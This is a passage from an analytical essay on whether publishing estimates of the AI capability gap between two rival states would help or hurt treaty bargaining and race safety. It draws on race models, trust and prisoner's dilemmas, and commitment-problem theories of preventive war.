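Early deals may also be fairer. Forethought compares them to a choice studied by the economist John Harsanyi, who showed in 1955 that rational people who did not know what position they would hold in society would choose the arrangement with the greatest total welfare, suitably weighted. Once states know their positions, the terms of a deal depend more on what each could get without one. Forethought accepts that the comparison is imperfect, because real governments already have some idea of where they will end up. It also worries that governments might give up enormous resources before they understand what those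 resources are worth.

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks it will be hard to remove the uncertainty about who will win. In *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, he argues that even experts disagree about what current AI can do, that new methods keep upsetting forecasts based on computing power, and that states do not know what their rivals have stolen. American officials discovered only in 2023 that the Chinese hacking operation Volt Typhoon had been inside critical US infrastructure for years. Drexler therefore thinks no state can be confident of winning, and he expects this to push states towards cooperation. He adds that confidence about the outcome could be dangerous, because a state that believed it was losing might take extreme measures, possibly including nuclear ones.

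If Drexler is right, however, publishing the gap would do less harm than the second diplomat fears. A nine-month lead today is a poor guide to who will win if a new method could overturn it next year. Suppose publishing the lead raises A's estimated chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6. In the square-root example, a race would then be worth 36 to A and an equal split would still be worth 50, so A would still prefer the split. Publication destroys the equal deal only if today's lead is a good predictor of the final result. Drexler wants more transparency, but of a limited kind that would let states verify each other's capabilities and constraints without seeing the details.

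### Ignorance has to be shared

The insurance argument assumes that A and B are uncertain about the same thing. This is an important difference from the offer examples in the previous section, where one state knew something the other did not.

Suppose A's chance of winning is either 90 or 10 per cent. A knows which, and B thinks the two equally likely. A mediator proposes an equal split. If A is strong, it refuses, because a race is worth 81 to it. If A is weak, it accepts. B can work this out, so if A accepts, B concludes that A is weak and that B's own chance of winning is 90 per cent. B then refuses. The states therefore cannot agree on an equal split, even though B does not know at the outset who will win. If the institute published A's strength, the states would lose no equal deal, and they could sign an unequal one.

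Each AI programme knows more about its own unreleased systems than its rival does, so governments are unlikely to be equally ignorant about the present gap. They are more likely to be equally ignorant about the future, because neither knows who will make the next important discovery. The second diplomat would therefore do better to oppose forecasts of who will win than estimates of current capability.

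Uncertainty might also fail to make governments cautious, since it helps only if each one realises that it could lose. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two sides could go to war each expecting to win, much as Blainey described.

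### Why a certain leader might still agree

The main reply to the second diplomat is that even a leader who knows their state will win the race may have a reason to compromise. If advanced AI escaped human control, it would harm the winner along with everyone else, whereas a missile mainly harms its target. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, call this shared harm a "public cost".

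If racing in the square-root example has a 0.3 chance of destroying everything, and an agreement removes that danger, a race is worth 0.7 × 10*p* to A, the same as a guaranteed share of 49*p*². Even if A is certain to win, it will accept any share above 49, so it narrowly accepts an equal split. The surplus rises from zero to 51 when A is certain to win, and from 50 to 75.5 at even odds. The institute could therefore publish anything about the gap without ruling out an equal split.

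However, A accepts an equal split only if the danger of racing ending in disaster is at least about 29 per cent. If the agreement reduced the danger to 10 per cent instead of removing it, A would want a share of about 60. A state that did not mind risk would accept an equal split only if the danger were at least 50 per cent. A smaller danger would still allow a deal, but on less equal terms.

In Roussel and colleagues' own model, the leader may not be the obstacle. Each of two states chooses to pause or to race. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and they let the harm from a catastrophe exceed the value of winning. Under some conditions, a leader that fears catastrophe and expects to stay ahead will pause, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. They also find that more uncertainty widens the conditions under which pausing is rational. This gives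 the second diplomat some support, but the uncertainty in their model is mainly about whether superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, can be built and how much capability that takes, rather than about who is ahead.

### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma

How much shared danger helps depends on how it compares with the prize. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a *trust dilemma*, in which each state would rather hold back if it expects its rival to do the same. In the paper's illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state therefore races only because it fears that the other will. With these payoffs, it should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than one-in-nine likely to do so. This is why Katzke and Futerman believe that even imperfect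 verification could sustain a treaty.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), reaches a more conditional conclusion. Two equal states each choose a normal or an accelerated pace of development, and if either accelerates, both face added danger. Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a state that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a 30 per cent chance of coming first. If neither accelerates, each can expect 60. If the added danger lowers each state's expected value by 10, a state that accelerates alone can expect 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 − 10 = 66. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each state is tempted to accelerate whatever the other does, and both end up with 50.

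If each state loses 25 from the danger, accelerating alone is worth only 51, less than the 60 from mutual restraint. The game then has the same structure as Katzke and Futerman's, and neither state wants to accelerate first. This happens when the loss exceeds what a state would otherwise expect to gain by accelerating alone instead of sharing in mutual restraint, which here is 16. The two works therefore agree about the logic but disagree about whether the danger in the real race is large enough to meet this condition.

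Katzke and Futerman argue for putting it on the cooperative side. The case for racing depends on superintelligence being able to defeat a great power's armed forces. Losing control of a system that strong would be catastrophic, and it could give one state so large an advantage only if progress were very fast, which would make control harder. On this view, the danger grows with the prize, whereas Abraham and colleagues treat the two as independent and leave any link between them to future work. Katzke and Futerman seem right about how bad a loss of control would be, but their argument is weaker on how likely one is, because fast progress could still be controlled and they take no position on the actual probability.

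They also give an example in which a state races despite the shared danger. The United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build it, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, which it considers equally bad whether or not China keeps control. It therefore builds, accepting a 10 per cent risk to avoid a 20 per cent one. If the institute then shows that China is much further behind than the United States believed, and the 20 per cent falls to 5, the United States would prefer to wait. In this case, publishing a large lead could persuade the leader to hold back, because it was racing out of fear.

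Abraham and colleagues want states to share information so that the risks become common knowledge and each can check that the others are keeping their promises. Their model assumes two equal countries with the same view of the dangers, so it does not show what happens when one learns it is ahead.

### When the leader doubts the danger

A shared danger influences a government only to the extent that the government believes in it. Suppose A is certain to win and thinks racing has a 5 per cent chance of ending in disaster. In the square-root example, A will then demand at least 90, however frightened B is. If the real chance of disaster is 30 per cent, A is refusing an equal split that would be slightly better for A than racing.

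Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States is ahead of China and will stay ahead. A leader who believed both statements and saw little danger would have no reason to concede much. *The Selfish Moratorium*, Roussel and colleagues' essay summarising their paper, accepts that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect racing to do them more good than harm. It also cites expert statements and opinion polls as evidence that concern is growing, though public concern is only indirect evidence of how a president would weigh the risk.

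An accurate estimate of the gap could help here if it showed that the leader's advantage was smaller than he thought. If it confirmed what he already believed, it would change little, and the institute would do better to publish what it knew about the danger. He might not believe those warnings, though, because he could suspect a weaker rival of trying to slow him down.

### Whether a deal made in ignorance survives its end

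If A and B sign an agreement while neither knows who will win, they will probably find out later, and the one that is ahead may then want to leave. Forethought accepts this, and adds that sanctions or a damaged reputation would do little to deter a state that expected to dominate the world. This is a form of the commitment problem, and keeping the institute's report sealed during the talks only postpones it.

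States will keep some bargains without enforcement even after they learn who has won. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) formally models the veil of uncertainty as strategies that states coordinate through a shared signal. Suppose two countries need an atmospheric monitoring station that is worth 10 to each and costs 6 to build, and they agree to toss a coin to decide who builds it. The loser would rather have won, but it keeps its promise because it knows that the other country will not build, and paying 6 for a station worth 10 is better than having none. An equal split of the gains from AI is different, because the state that turns out to be ahead can do better by leaving.

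Shared danger can also hold an agreement together. With the 0.3 chance of disaster, a race is worth only about 40 to A even with a 90 per cent chance of winning, so A prefers the equal split it signed. If A's laboratories then make a safety breakthrough that cuts the danger to 0.1, the race is worth about 66 and A wants to leave. Progress on safety could therefore undermine the agreement, unless the two states shared the breakthrough on terms that gave both a reason to stay.

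States could instead sign for a limited period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. Forethought suggests the review provision may have made the treaty possible. In an AI agreement, however, the leader would demand better terms at the review, and both sides might race beforehand to strengthen their positions.

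Forethought also suggests that the two powers could grow in step, each ready to retaliate if the other starts to pull ahead. No single breach could then be decisive, and neither state would gain much by cheating. This works only if each can observe the other's resources and capabilities well enough to notice a breach in time. A and B might therefore have good reason to keep the institute's report sealed until they had signed, and to ask for regular reports afterwards.

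## Race models in which the effect depends on the size of the gap

If the talks fail, A and B will race, and what the institute has told them could change how carefully they do it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) concluded in *Racing to the Precipice* that competitors take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. That result depends heavily on the assumption that even a tiny lead decides the race. If luck also plays a part, publishing the gap in capabilities often makes the race safer.

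### A race that the highest score always wins

Emery-Xu and colleagues based their model on the 2013 model. In both, a team's score is its *capability* minus its *safety level*, and the winner's safety level is the chance that its AI avoids a disaster. In the 2013 model, however, the team with the highest score always wins. Capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum, and safety runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).

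Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*. At an enmity of 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, or *range*, determines how much ability matters compared with recklessness. Abandoning all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so a reckless team can overcome any difference in capability if the range is 0.5, but often cannot if the range is 3.

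Armstrong and colleagues compare three information conditions. In the public condition, every team knows every team's capability. Suppose A leads B by 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. If A sets its safety at 0.9, B can win with a safety level just under 0.6. Winning that way is worth almost 0.6 to B, while letting A win is worth only 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so B overtakes. To prevent this, A must cut its safety until B no longer gains by overtaking. If A sets its safety at 0.6, B would have to drop to just under 0.3 to win. Letting A win is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so B does not overtake.

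More generally, if A's safety is *s* and the gap is *d*, B gets almost *s* − *d* from overtaking and (1 − *e*)*s* from losing. These are equal when *s* = *d*/*e*, so A's safety is the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.3, A takes a 40 per cent risk of disaster at an enmity of 0.5 and a 70 per cent risk at an enmity of 1.

In the private condition, each team knows only its own capability. When there are two teams, each sets its safety at its capability divided by 1 + *e*, again capped at 1. A strong team can take precautions and still probably win, whereas a weak team takes fewer to improve its chances.

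In the condition with no information, a team does not know even its own capability. Two teams then both set their safety at the range divided by twice the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a range of 2 and an enmity of 1, both take full precautions. If one team cut its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning would rise by about 5 percentage points, but it would also add a 10 per cent risk of disaster to the half of races it would have won anyway, which cancels the gain.

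The formulas give these average risks of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | Range | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. Armstrong and colleagues think AI developers may be close to this condition, because they know what resources they have but not how hard AI is to build. That was much less true of the leading laboratories by 2026. The institute cannot make governments forget what they know about their own AI, so in deciding whether to publish, it is choosing between the private and public conditions.

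### Wide gaps and narrow gaps

The averages include both races that disclosure makes safer and races that it makes more dangerous. Suppose the range is 2, enmity is 1 and A's capability is 1.6. If A knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at 0.8 and takes a 20 per cent risk of disaster, whatever B's capability is. If A then learns that B's capability is 0.4, the gap of 1.2 lets it take full precautions and the risk disappears. If A instead learns that B's capability is 1.5, it cuts its safety to 0.1 because the gap is only 0.1, and the risk rises to 90 per cent.

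With these values, disclosure makes the race safer when B has less than half of A's capability and more dangerous when B has more than half. The two cases are equally likely, but the average risk rises from 33 to 42 per cent because safety cannot go above 1. A lead of 1 is already enough for A to take full precautions, so a lead of 1.5 is no safer and cannot offset the danger of close races.

Lower enmity reduces risk more under disclosure than under secrecy. At an enmity of 0.5 and a range of 0.5, disclosure makes the race safer whenever B has less than two-thirds of A's capability. The average risk at these values is 67 per cent under disclosure and 78 per cent under secrecy. At the same enmity, secrecy becomes safer on average once the range exceeds about 1.67.

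Armstrong and colleagues explain why secrecy is safer when the range of capabilities is large. If capabilities are private, the winner takes risks only when its own capability is low, which requires both teams to be weak. If they are public, the teams only have to be close in capability for the winner to take risks, which is much more likely. At an enmity of 1 and a range of 10, the risk is about 1 per cent with private capabilities and 10 per cent with public ones.

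The risk also depends on the number of teams. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and a range of 3, it is 50 per cent in the private condition and 54 per cent in the public one. Both figures are far higher than for two teams, but disclosure adds less danger. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that dividing an industry among more firms makes disaster more likely, because the firms put more of their combined resources into speed. The United States and China each have several leading laboratories, so treating them as two teams probably understates the danger unless each government can control its own companies.

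### When a small lead does not guarantee victory

In the 2013 model, if two teams have almost the same score, the slightest relaxation of precautions turns certain defeat into certain victory. Two equal teams that know they are equal therefore keep cutting precautions to get ahead of each other until neither takes any, and disaster is certain. Real research is less predictable, so a small sacrifice of safety should improve a team's chance of winning only slightly.

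Emery-Xu and colleagues remove the jump by using a *logistic contest*, in which a state's chance of winning rises smoothly with its lead. If state A's performance exceeds state B's by *k*, A wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*mk*)), where *m* is *decisiveness*. At a decisiveness of 0, each state has a 50 per cent chance of winning whatever the states do. A lead of 0.1 gives A a 55 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 2, 65 per cent when it is 6 and 88 per cent when it is 20. As decisiveness grows without limit, the contest approaches the one in the 2013 model.

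This makes a large difference to states that know they are equally capable. If one of them cuts its safety level by a small amount *x*, its chance of winning rises by *mx*/4. Winning instead of losing is worth *e* times the safety level, and the extra risk lowers the state's expected payoff by *x*/2, because it wins half the time. The gain equals the loss at a safety level of 2/(*me*), so both states choose that level, or 1 if 2/(*me*) is greater than 1. At a decisiveness of 5 and an enmity of 0.9, they choose about 0.44, and the risk of disaster is 56 per cent instead of 100.

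Solving the model for other gaps with the same values gives the following risks when capabilities are public:

| Gap in capability | Highest score always wins | Logistic contest, decisiveness 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 41% |
| 1 | 0% | 10% |

Revealing a wide gap still calms the race and revealing a narrow one still intensifies it, but luck makes the difference smaller. Luck makes a close race less dangerous because cutting corners no longer guarantees victory. It makes a wide-gap race slightly more dangerous because the laggard might win. With a gap of 1, B wins about 16 per cent of the time, and its safety level is only about a third.

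To compare disclosure with secrecy, Emery-Xu and colleagues average over all the gaps that chance might produce. In the case they plot, with a range of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. The crossover occurs because two states that know they are close quickly become more careful as luck matters more. If capabilities are private, a weak state still suspects that it is behind and takes risks to catch up, so safety improves more slowly.

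A decisiveness of 6 is high. The average gap between two random capabilities in this range is 0.48, and a leader with that gap would have about a 95 per cent chance of winning if both states took equal precautions. So in the plotted case, secrecy is safer only if a typical lead makes victory almost certain. If Drexler is right that no state can be confident of winning an AI race, publishing the gap should usually reduce the danger.

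The number 6 depends on the model's parameters, though. With a range of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49.5 per cent whether information is private or public. The extra danger from disclosure must therefore fade in the plotted case as decisiveness becomes extreme. With a range of 3 it would not fade, since the same formulas give a risk of 13 per cent with private information and 27 per cent with public information.

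Decisiveness may also change during a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody could say how much an extra dollar of research would help. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for American officials to forecast how long the bomb would take. If AI follows this pattern, the institute could calm the race by publishing the gap early, but publishing the same gap near the end could make both states reckless.

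In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager cite as some evidence for their version that leading AI laboratories regularly publish results about their capabilities but still invest a lot in safety, which the 2013 model would not predict. This is weak support, because laboratories might invest in safety to satisfy customers or regulators, and publishing some results is far from revealing everything. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also warn readers not to rely too much on any one model, including their own.

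### Historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues match their predictions to four historical cases. They class the American missile build-up of the late 1950s as a risky race with a hidden gap that the laggard believed was large. They class the space race as a dangerous race with a narrow, public gap. The United States pursued its satellite programme with little urgency until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik I in October 1957, then launched its own satellite within four months.

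South Africa's secret nuclear programme is their example of a narrow gap that stayed hidden and caused little racing. The country built its first weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without prompting its rivals to do the same. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is their example of a wide, public gap. Under the treaty, most states without nuclear weapons have chosen not to compete with those that have them.

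These cases illustrate the theory but do not test it, because there is only one case for each prediction and the cases differ in many ways besides information. States that joined the treaty received help with civilian nuclear technology and risked punishment if they built weapons, so they would have had reasons to hold back even if the gap had been smaller. South Africa is an odd example of a close race, since it was not trying to beat a rival to the technology. Sputnik made the Americans hurry, which shows that disclosure can speed up a race. But a failed satellite launch does not ruin both sides, so the case does not show that disclosure makes governments accept a greater risk of shared disaster.

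### Races that continue after the news

In both models, capability is fixed and each state chooses its safety level only once. In a real AI race, a state that is behind could respond to the institute's report by buying more computing power or recruiting more researchers. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that such races are usually too short for states to increase their budgets much. That is doubtful for AI, where companies have raised their spending enormously within a few years. If B reacts to a nine-month gap by spending more instead of giving up, publication may not have the calming effect that the models predict.

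A wide gap may not reduce the risk of disaster, even if neither state spends more. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a dynamic model by Stafford and colleagues in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high, because the laggard then has more reason to gamble. If the laggard can cause a disaster while testing its own system, its recklessness matters even when it loses the race. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let both states' safety levels affect the outcome, the risk rises with the loser's share of responsibility, whether capabilities are public or private.

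*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which competitors can respond to each other over time. Two firms keep developing a dangerous technology until they decide to stop for good. If each can see immediately when the other stops, a firm that stops at a sufficiently dangerous point knows its rival will stop too. If they find out too slowly, neither may be willing to stop first, and both may race until disaster strikes.

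Faster monitoring does not always help in this model. If each firm is also moderately worried that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop, faster monitoring can make it attractive to wait for proof that the rival has stopped, so neither stops early. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when monitoring is faster still. Fudenberg and Koh therefore call transparency "double-edged". The danger here is that each firm is tempted to let the other stop first, whereas in the 2013 model the danger comes from discovering that a rival is close behind.

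The second model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) covers restraint that competitors can reverse. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and both firms face a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced of their systems gets ahead of that research. They can avoid the risk by *pacing*, which means developing AI no faster than safety research allows. But each firm can hide a new system for a fixed time before releasing it, and its rival cannot respond until the release.

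Suppose two firms are pacing AI development to match safety research, which advances half as fast as they could develop AI at full speed. If one secretly races for six months before its rival notices, it gains a lead worth three months of full-speed development, and keeps that lead if the rival starts racing too. If the rival notices after one month, the lead is worth only two weeks. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster detection can keep firms pacing when the danger is moderate. Firms race however quickly they would be caught if the danger is low compared with the profits, while pacing can last however long detection takes if the danger is high enough.

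They write about firms but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. For governments, the model supports regular reports on unreleased systems more than it supports a single announcement that A leads by nine months, because the firms start level and know it, and transparency helps by revealing that one of them has sped up. This is close to verifying compliance, although the evidence is a measurement of capability. The model also assumes that a hidden system cannot cause a disaster before its release, so it probably understates the danger of secret development.

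Some recent race models don't help with the institute's decision. For example, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the two competitors are identical, so there is no gap to reveal.

### What a more dangerous race does to an agreement

The 2013 and 2023 models describe the outside options of states A and B, meaning what happens if they do not reach an agreement. Disclosure that makes the race more dangerous also makes avoiding it more valuable, and may allow a deal that was impossible before.

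Suppose success is worth 100 in the close race where A's capability is 1.6 and B's is 1.5, with a range of 2 and an enmity of 1. When each state knows only its own capability, A thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning and plans a safety level of 0.8, so it values the race at 64. B thinks it has a 75 per cent chance and plans a safety level of 0.75, so it values the race at about 56. A treaty that guaranteed full precautions and divided the gains would be worth 100 in total, but the two states would want about 120 between them, so there is no bargaining range.

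If the institute publishes both capabilities, A knows it would have to cut its safety to 0.1 to stay ahead. Racing is then worth 10 to A and nothing to B, so any division that gives A at least 10 leaves neither worse off than racing would. Publication makes an unrestrained race more dangerous, raising the risk from 20 to 90 per cent, but it also removes the mutual optimism that prevented an agreement. It therefore helps only if the states then sign one.

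The result is different if B's capability is only 0.4. Before publication, A values the race at 64 and B values it at 4, which leaves a surplus of 32. After publication, A can win with full precautions, so racing is worth 100 to A and a treaty has nothing to add. B loses its chance of a share. Disclosure prevents an agreement but also removes the risk of disaster, so the number of treaties signed would be a poor measure of its benefits.

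Making an agreement more valuable does not make it easier to enforce. Suppose the states in the close race agree to take full precautions and divide the gains equally. B, which is 0.1 behind, could secretly lower its own safety to just under 0.9 and overtake A. It would win for certain and face slightly more than a 10 per cent risk of disaster. If it kept all the gains, cheating would be worth almost 90 to it, compared with 50 from keeping the agreement. To catch this, inspectors would have to detect a small relaxation of precautions. With a gap of 1.2, B could not overtake A even by abandoning all its precautions.

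When luck affects who wins, however, a gap can also make a pause harder to maintain, because the state that is behind can gain more by racing. In one version of Roussel and colleagues' pause-or-race model, the winner gets everything and A's lead gives it a 73 per cent chance of winning if both states pause. Racing while the other pauses would raise A's chance to 92 per cent, but would raise B's much more, from 27 to 62 per cent.

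In the model, A, which is ahead, will keep to the pause if it thinks losing control of AI is at least 0.4 times as bad as winning is good. B, which is behind, will keep to it only if it puts this ratio at 2.8 or more. For two equal states, the threshold is about 1.6 for both. So if both put the ratio at 2, they can maintain a pause when they know they are level, but B will break it when it knows it is this far behind.

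Roussel and colleagues conjecture that uncertainty about the gap would make a pause easier to maintain, though they do not model it. A simple extension of the example supports this conjecture. Suppose the states know that one of them has this lead but not which. Each would have an even chance of winning if both paused, and racing alone would raise that to about 77 per cent on average. Both would keep to the pause if they put the harm from losing control at about 1.4 or more. The pause therefore holds at 2, but publishing the leader's name would break it. As with the insurance argument, this works only if both states are equally ignorant. If B already suspects that it is behind, it will still be tempted to race even if the institute publishes nothing.

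Armstrong and colleagues recommend more secrecy when enmity is high or the range is large, but they add in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with building trust and so make agreements harder to reach. By their formulas, this could matter a great deal. With a range of 2 and an enmity of 1, publishing capabilities raises the risk from 33 to 42 per cent. If openness also reduced enmity to about 0.76, the risk would return to 33 per cent, and at an enmity of 0.5 it would be 23 per cent. The model treats enmity as fixed, so it cannot show whether openness would reduce it. A government that discovered its rival was closer than it had thought might become more hostile.

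## When disclosure shows that one side's lead will grow

Suppose the institute reports that A leads by nine months today and will probably lead by three years before long, because its AI systems have begun to speed up its own research. B's government now knows that its bargaining position will get worse. If both governments believe the report, neither is bluffing or guessing about the other's strength. A deal could still fail because of the commitment problem, since A will later have the power and the motive to rewrite whatever it signs today.

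### A promise the leader would not keep

Suppose control of advanced AI is worth 100 in the present and 300 in the future. B can accept A's terms or try to stop A by force, and the winner of a conflict keeps everything from then on. B has a 0.5 chance of winning if it acts now and 0.1 if it waits. A conflict reduces each side's payoff by 10.

Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 400 − 10 = 190 to each state. Dividing the present and the future equally would give each 200, so both would prefer that. But once A's lead has grown, B could expect only 0.1 × 300 − 10 = 20 from fighting, so A could cut B's share of the future to 20 without provoking a conflict. B can foresee this, and it fights now because even if A gave it everything in the present, B could count on only 100 + 20 = 120, which is less than 190.

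The example follows Fearon's model of preventive war, in which the rising state sets new terms in every period. He points out that such a war happens partly because the two states agree about their relative strength. The peace B would later have to accept is bad enough to give it a reason to fight now, even if it doesn't expect A to attack. Any government in A's position would be tempted to ask for more, so B doesn't need to think A is unusually greedy.

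A more generous leading state would not solve the problem. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) allows the rising state to promise its rival anything that leaves the rising state no worse off than if it fought later. A could expect 0.9 × 300 − 10 = 260 from a later conflict, so it could credibly promise B the remaining 40 of the future's value. That raises B's best deal to 140, still well short of 190.

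Powell's general condition is that bargaining fails when the amount one side can take by force rises by more than the surplus from peace. Here, A's expected gain from fighting rises by 70, from 190 to 260, while the surplus is only 400 − 380 = 20. He thinks the same difficulty lies behind disputes over prizes that states seem unable to divide, because drawing lots would settle the dispute only if the loser honoured the result.

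Fearon finds some of this reasoning in 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army, which would have let Russia press harder against Austria-Hungary in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

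### What ignorance of the trend is worth

If B wrongly expected its chances to stay even, it would value its future at 0.5 × 300 − 10 = 140 and accept 50 in the present. Once A's lead grew, B would have to settle for only 20 more, leaving B with 70 and A with 330. If the institute reveals the trend in time, A and B fight, and each can expect 190. Disclosure therefore lowers their combined expected total by 20 but makes B 120 better off.

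So B has good reason to want the forecast, even though publishing it causes a conflict, and A has good reason to suppress it. In the model, B is too weak to fight by the time it discovers the truth. A real government that felt cheated might fight anyway, in which case its ignorance would only have postponed the conflict.

Even before the institute publishes anything, B will probably suspect that A's lead will grow. Suppose neither government knows whether it will, B puts the chance at *q*, and B's odds stay even if it does not. The most A can offer B is then worth 240 − 120*q*, which is at least 190 if *q* is no more than about 0.42.

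At *q* = 0.3, B keeps the peace without a forecast, and a reliable one would cause a conflict three times in ten. At *q* = 0.5, B attacks without a forecast, and a reliable one would prevent the conflict half the time by showing that the lead will not grow. A reliable forecast can therefore raise or lower the risk of conflict, depending on whether B would have attacked without it.

This assumes that B gives the forecast the right weight. Schub argues in *Are You Certain?* that certainty about an opponent's military strength promotes peace when the evidence justifies it, but that leaders and advisers often exaggerate how precise their information is. He expects this error to be most common when diplomats have no part in making the estimates or when leaders have no combat experience. If the evidence supported a 30 per cent chance that A would pull away and B's advisers presented it as a near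 certainty, B would attack when it should have signed an agreement. Forecasts of AI progress are uncertain enough to make this a serious worry, so the institute would do better to publish a range of outcomes than a date.

### Models that combine uncertainty with shifting power

In models where uncertainty about strength is the only obstacle to peace, fighting tends to end once it has shown the two sides how strong they are. *Information, Commitment, and War* (Wolford, Reiter and Carrubba, 2011) adds shifting power and finds that learning can instead prolong the fighting. A state may fight on because it has learned from the war that its opponent will become unacceptably strong, and its war aims grow as it becomes more confident of this. If B began with a small cyberattack on A's laboratories and discovered that they were further ahead than it had thought, it might escalate instead of settling.

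Powell describes a similar case before the Second World War. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions while they were unsure what Hitler wanted. War came after Britain grew more confident that he wanted more than it was willing to give. More information would have led Britain to that conclusion sooner, but it would not have produced a deal.

The case for disclosure is much stronger if A can still choose whether its lead grows. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investment, which a government chooses to make, and not from economic growth, which it can't easily stop. The paper finds that peace prevails when the investment is perfectly transparent, because the threat of preventive war deters states from investing. If a rival can't detect the investment, a state may be tempted to invest secretly and present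 the rival with the finished result. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is investing.

For example, using the earlier numbers, suppose that A's lead will grow only if it builds a vast new group of data centres, and that the two states have agreed to equal shares. If A does not build them, each state gets 200. If A builds them openly, B attacks before they are ready, and A gets 190 minus whatever it spent on them. A therefore does not build them, and B has no reason to attack.

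If A could build in secret, it would take 50 in the present and 280 in the future, or 330 in all. B would get only 50 and 20, or 70 in all. Attacking is worth 190 to B, so B would rather attack than keep to the agreement if it thinks the chance that A is cheating is more than about 8 per cent. B might well attack even if A had built nothing. Reliable monitoring would remove A's temptation to cheat and B's reason to attack on suspicion.

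The results are less clear-cut when progress depends partly on luck. Bas and Coe's *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016) models a state that may be developing nuclear weapons and a rival that observes its progress imperfectly. Unless the two make a deal, the rival waits to attack until success seems imminent. It may wait too long and be surprised when the state acquires the weapons, or it may start a war by mistake because it overestimates the state's progress.

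Better estimates of when a programme will be completed should reduce both errors. But Bas and Coe also find that improving a rival's monitoring can encourage proliferation. One possible reason is that a government that trusts its estimates can wait longer before acting against a programme, which makes starting one less risky.

### AI research that accelerates itself

An intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development, could shift power unusually fast and turn a lead of a few months into a very large one. *Freeing Thucydides*, an essay on how AI might end conflicts between rising and declining powers, says that faster change usually makes commitment problems worse, but that the higher stakes also increase the pressure to negotiate.

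The blogger OscarD (2025) argues in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that a rival's growing lead could give states a self-interested reason to attack first. He thinks a country that builds superintelligence alone has a better than even chance of gaining a *decisive strategic advantage*, or enough power to dominate everyone else. Like Forethought, he expects nobody could hold such a country to its earlier promises. Its rivals might gladly let it build superintelligence first if it could guarantee to share the benefits, but without that guarantee they would depend on its goodwill.

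OscarD thinks more common knowledge about AI capabilities would probably make war less likely, but he is unsure because a country that learned more about its rival might become more worried. The example suggests his doubt is justified, because although publishing the present gap might settle an argument about terms, publishing the trend could convince B that no terms would last.

The argument for preventive attack depends heavily on how decisive AI turns out to be. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists preventive war among the dangers of racing to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that at least matches the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive work. The paper also questions whether the first state to build AGI could dominate the others. In the example, A can still buy B off if B's chance of prevailing never falls below one-third. A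 large lead in AI might reduce B's chance without pushing it below that level.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, however, that the incentive to attack comes from the *belief* that AGI would be decisive. A government could therefore start a war even if AGI would not have given its rival a decisive advantage.

Another objection is that the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so attacking the other's AI programme could reduce the attacker's payoff by far more than 10. If conflict would reduce B's payoff by 100, fighting now would be worth only 100 to B, and A could match that by giving up the whole of the present. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from building an atomic bomb, even while it had a nuclear monopoly. OscarD would answer that superintelligence might undermine a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If B expected that, its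 fear of nuclear war would be a reason to act while its own weapons still deterred A.

### Deterrence that depends on seeing the rival's progress

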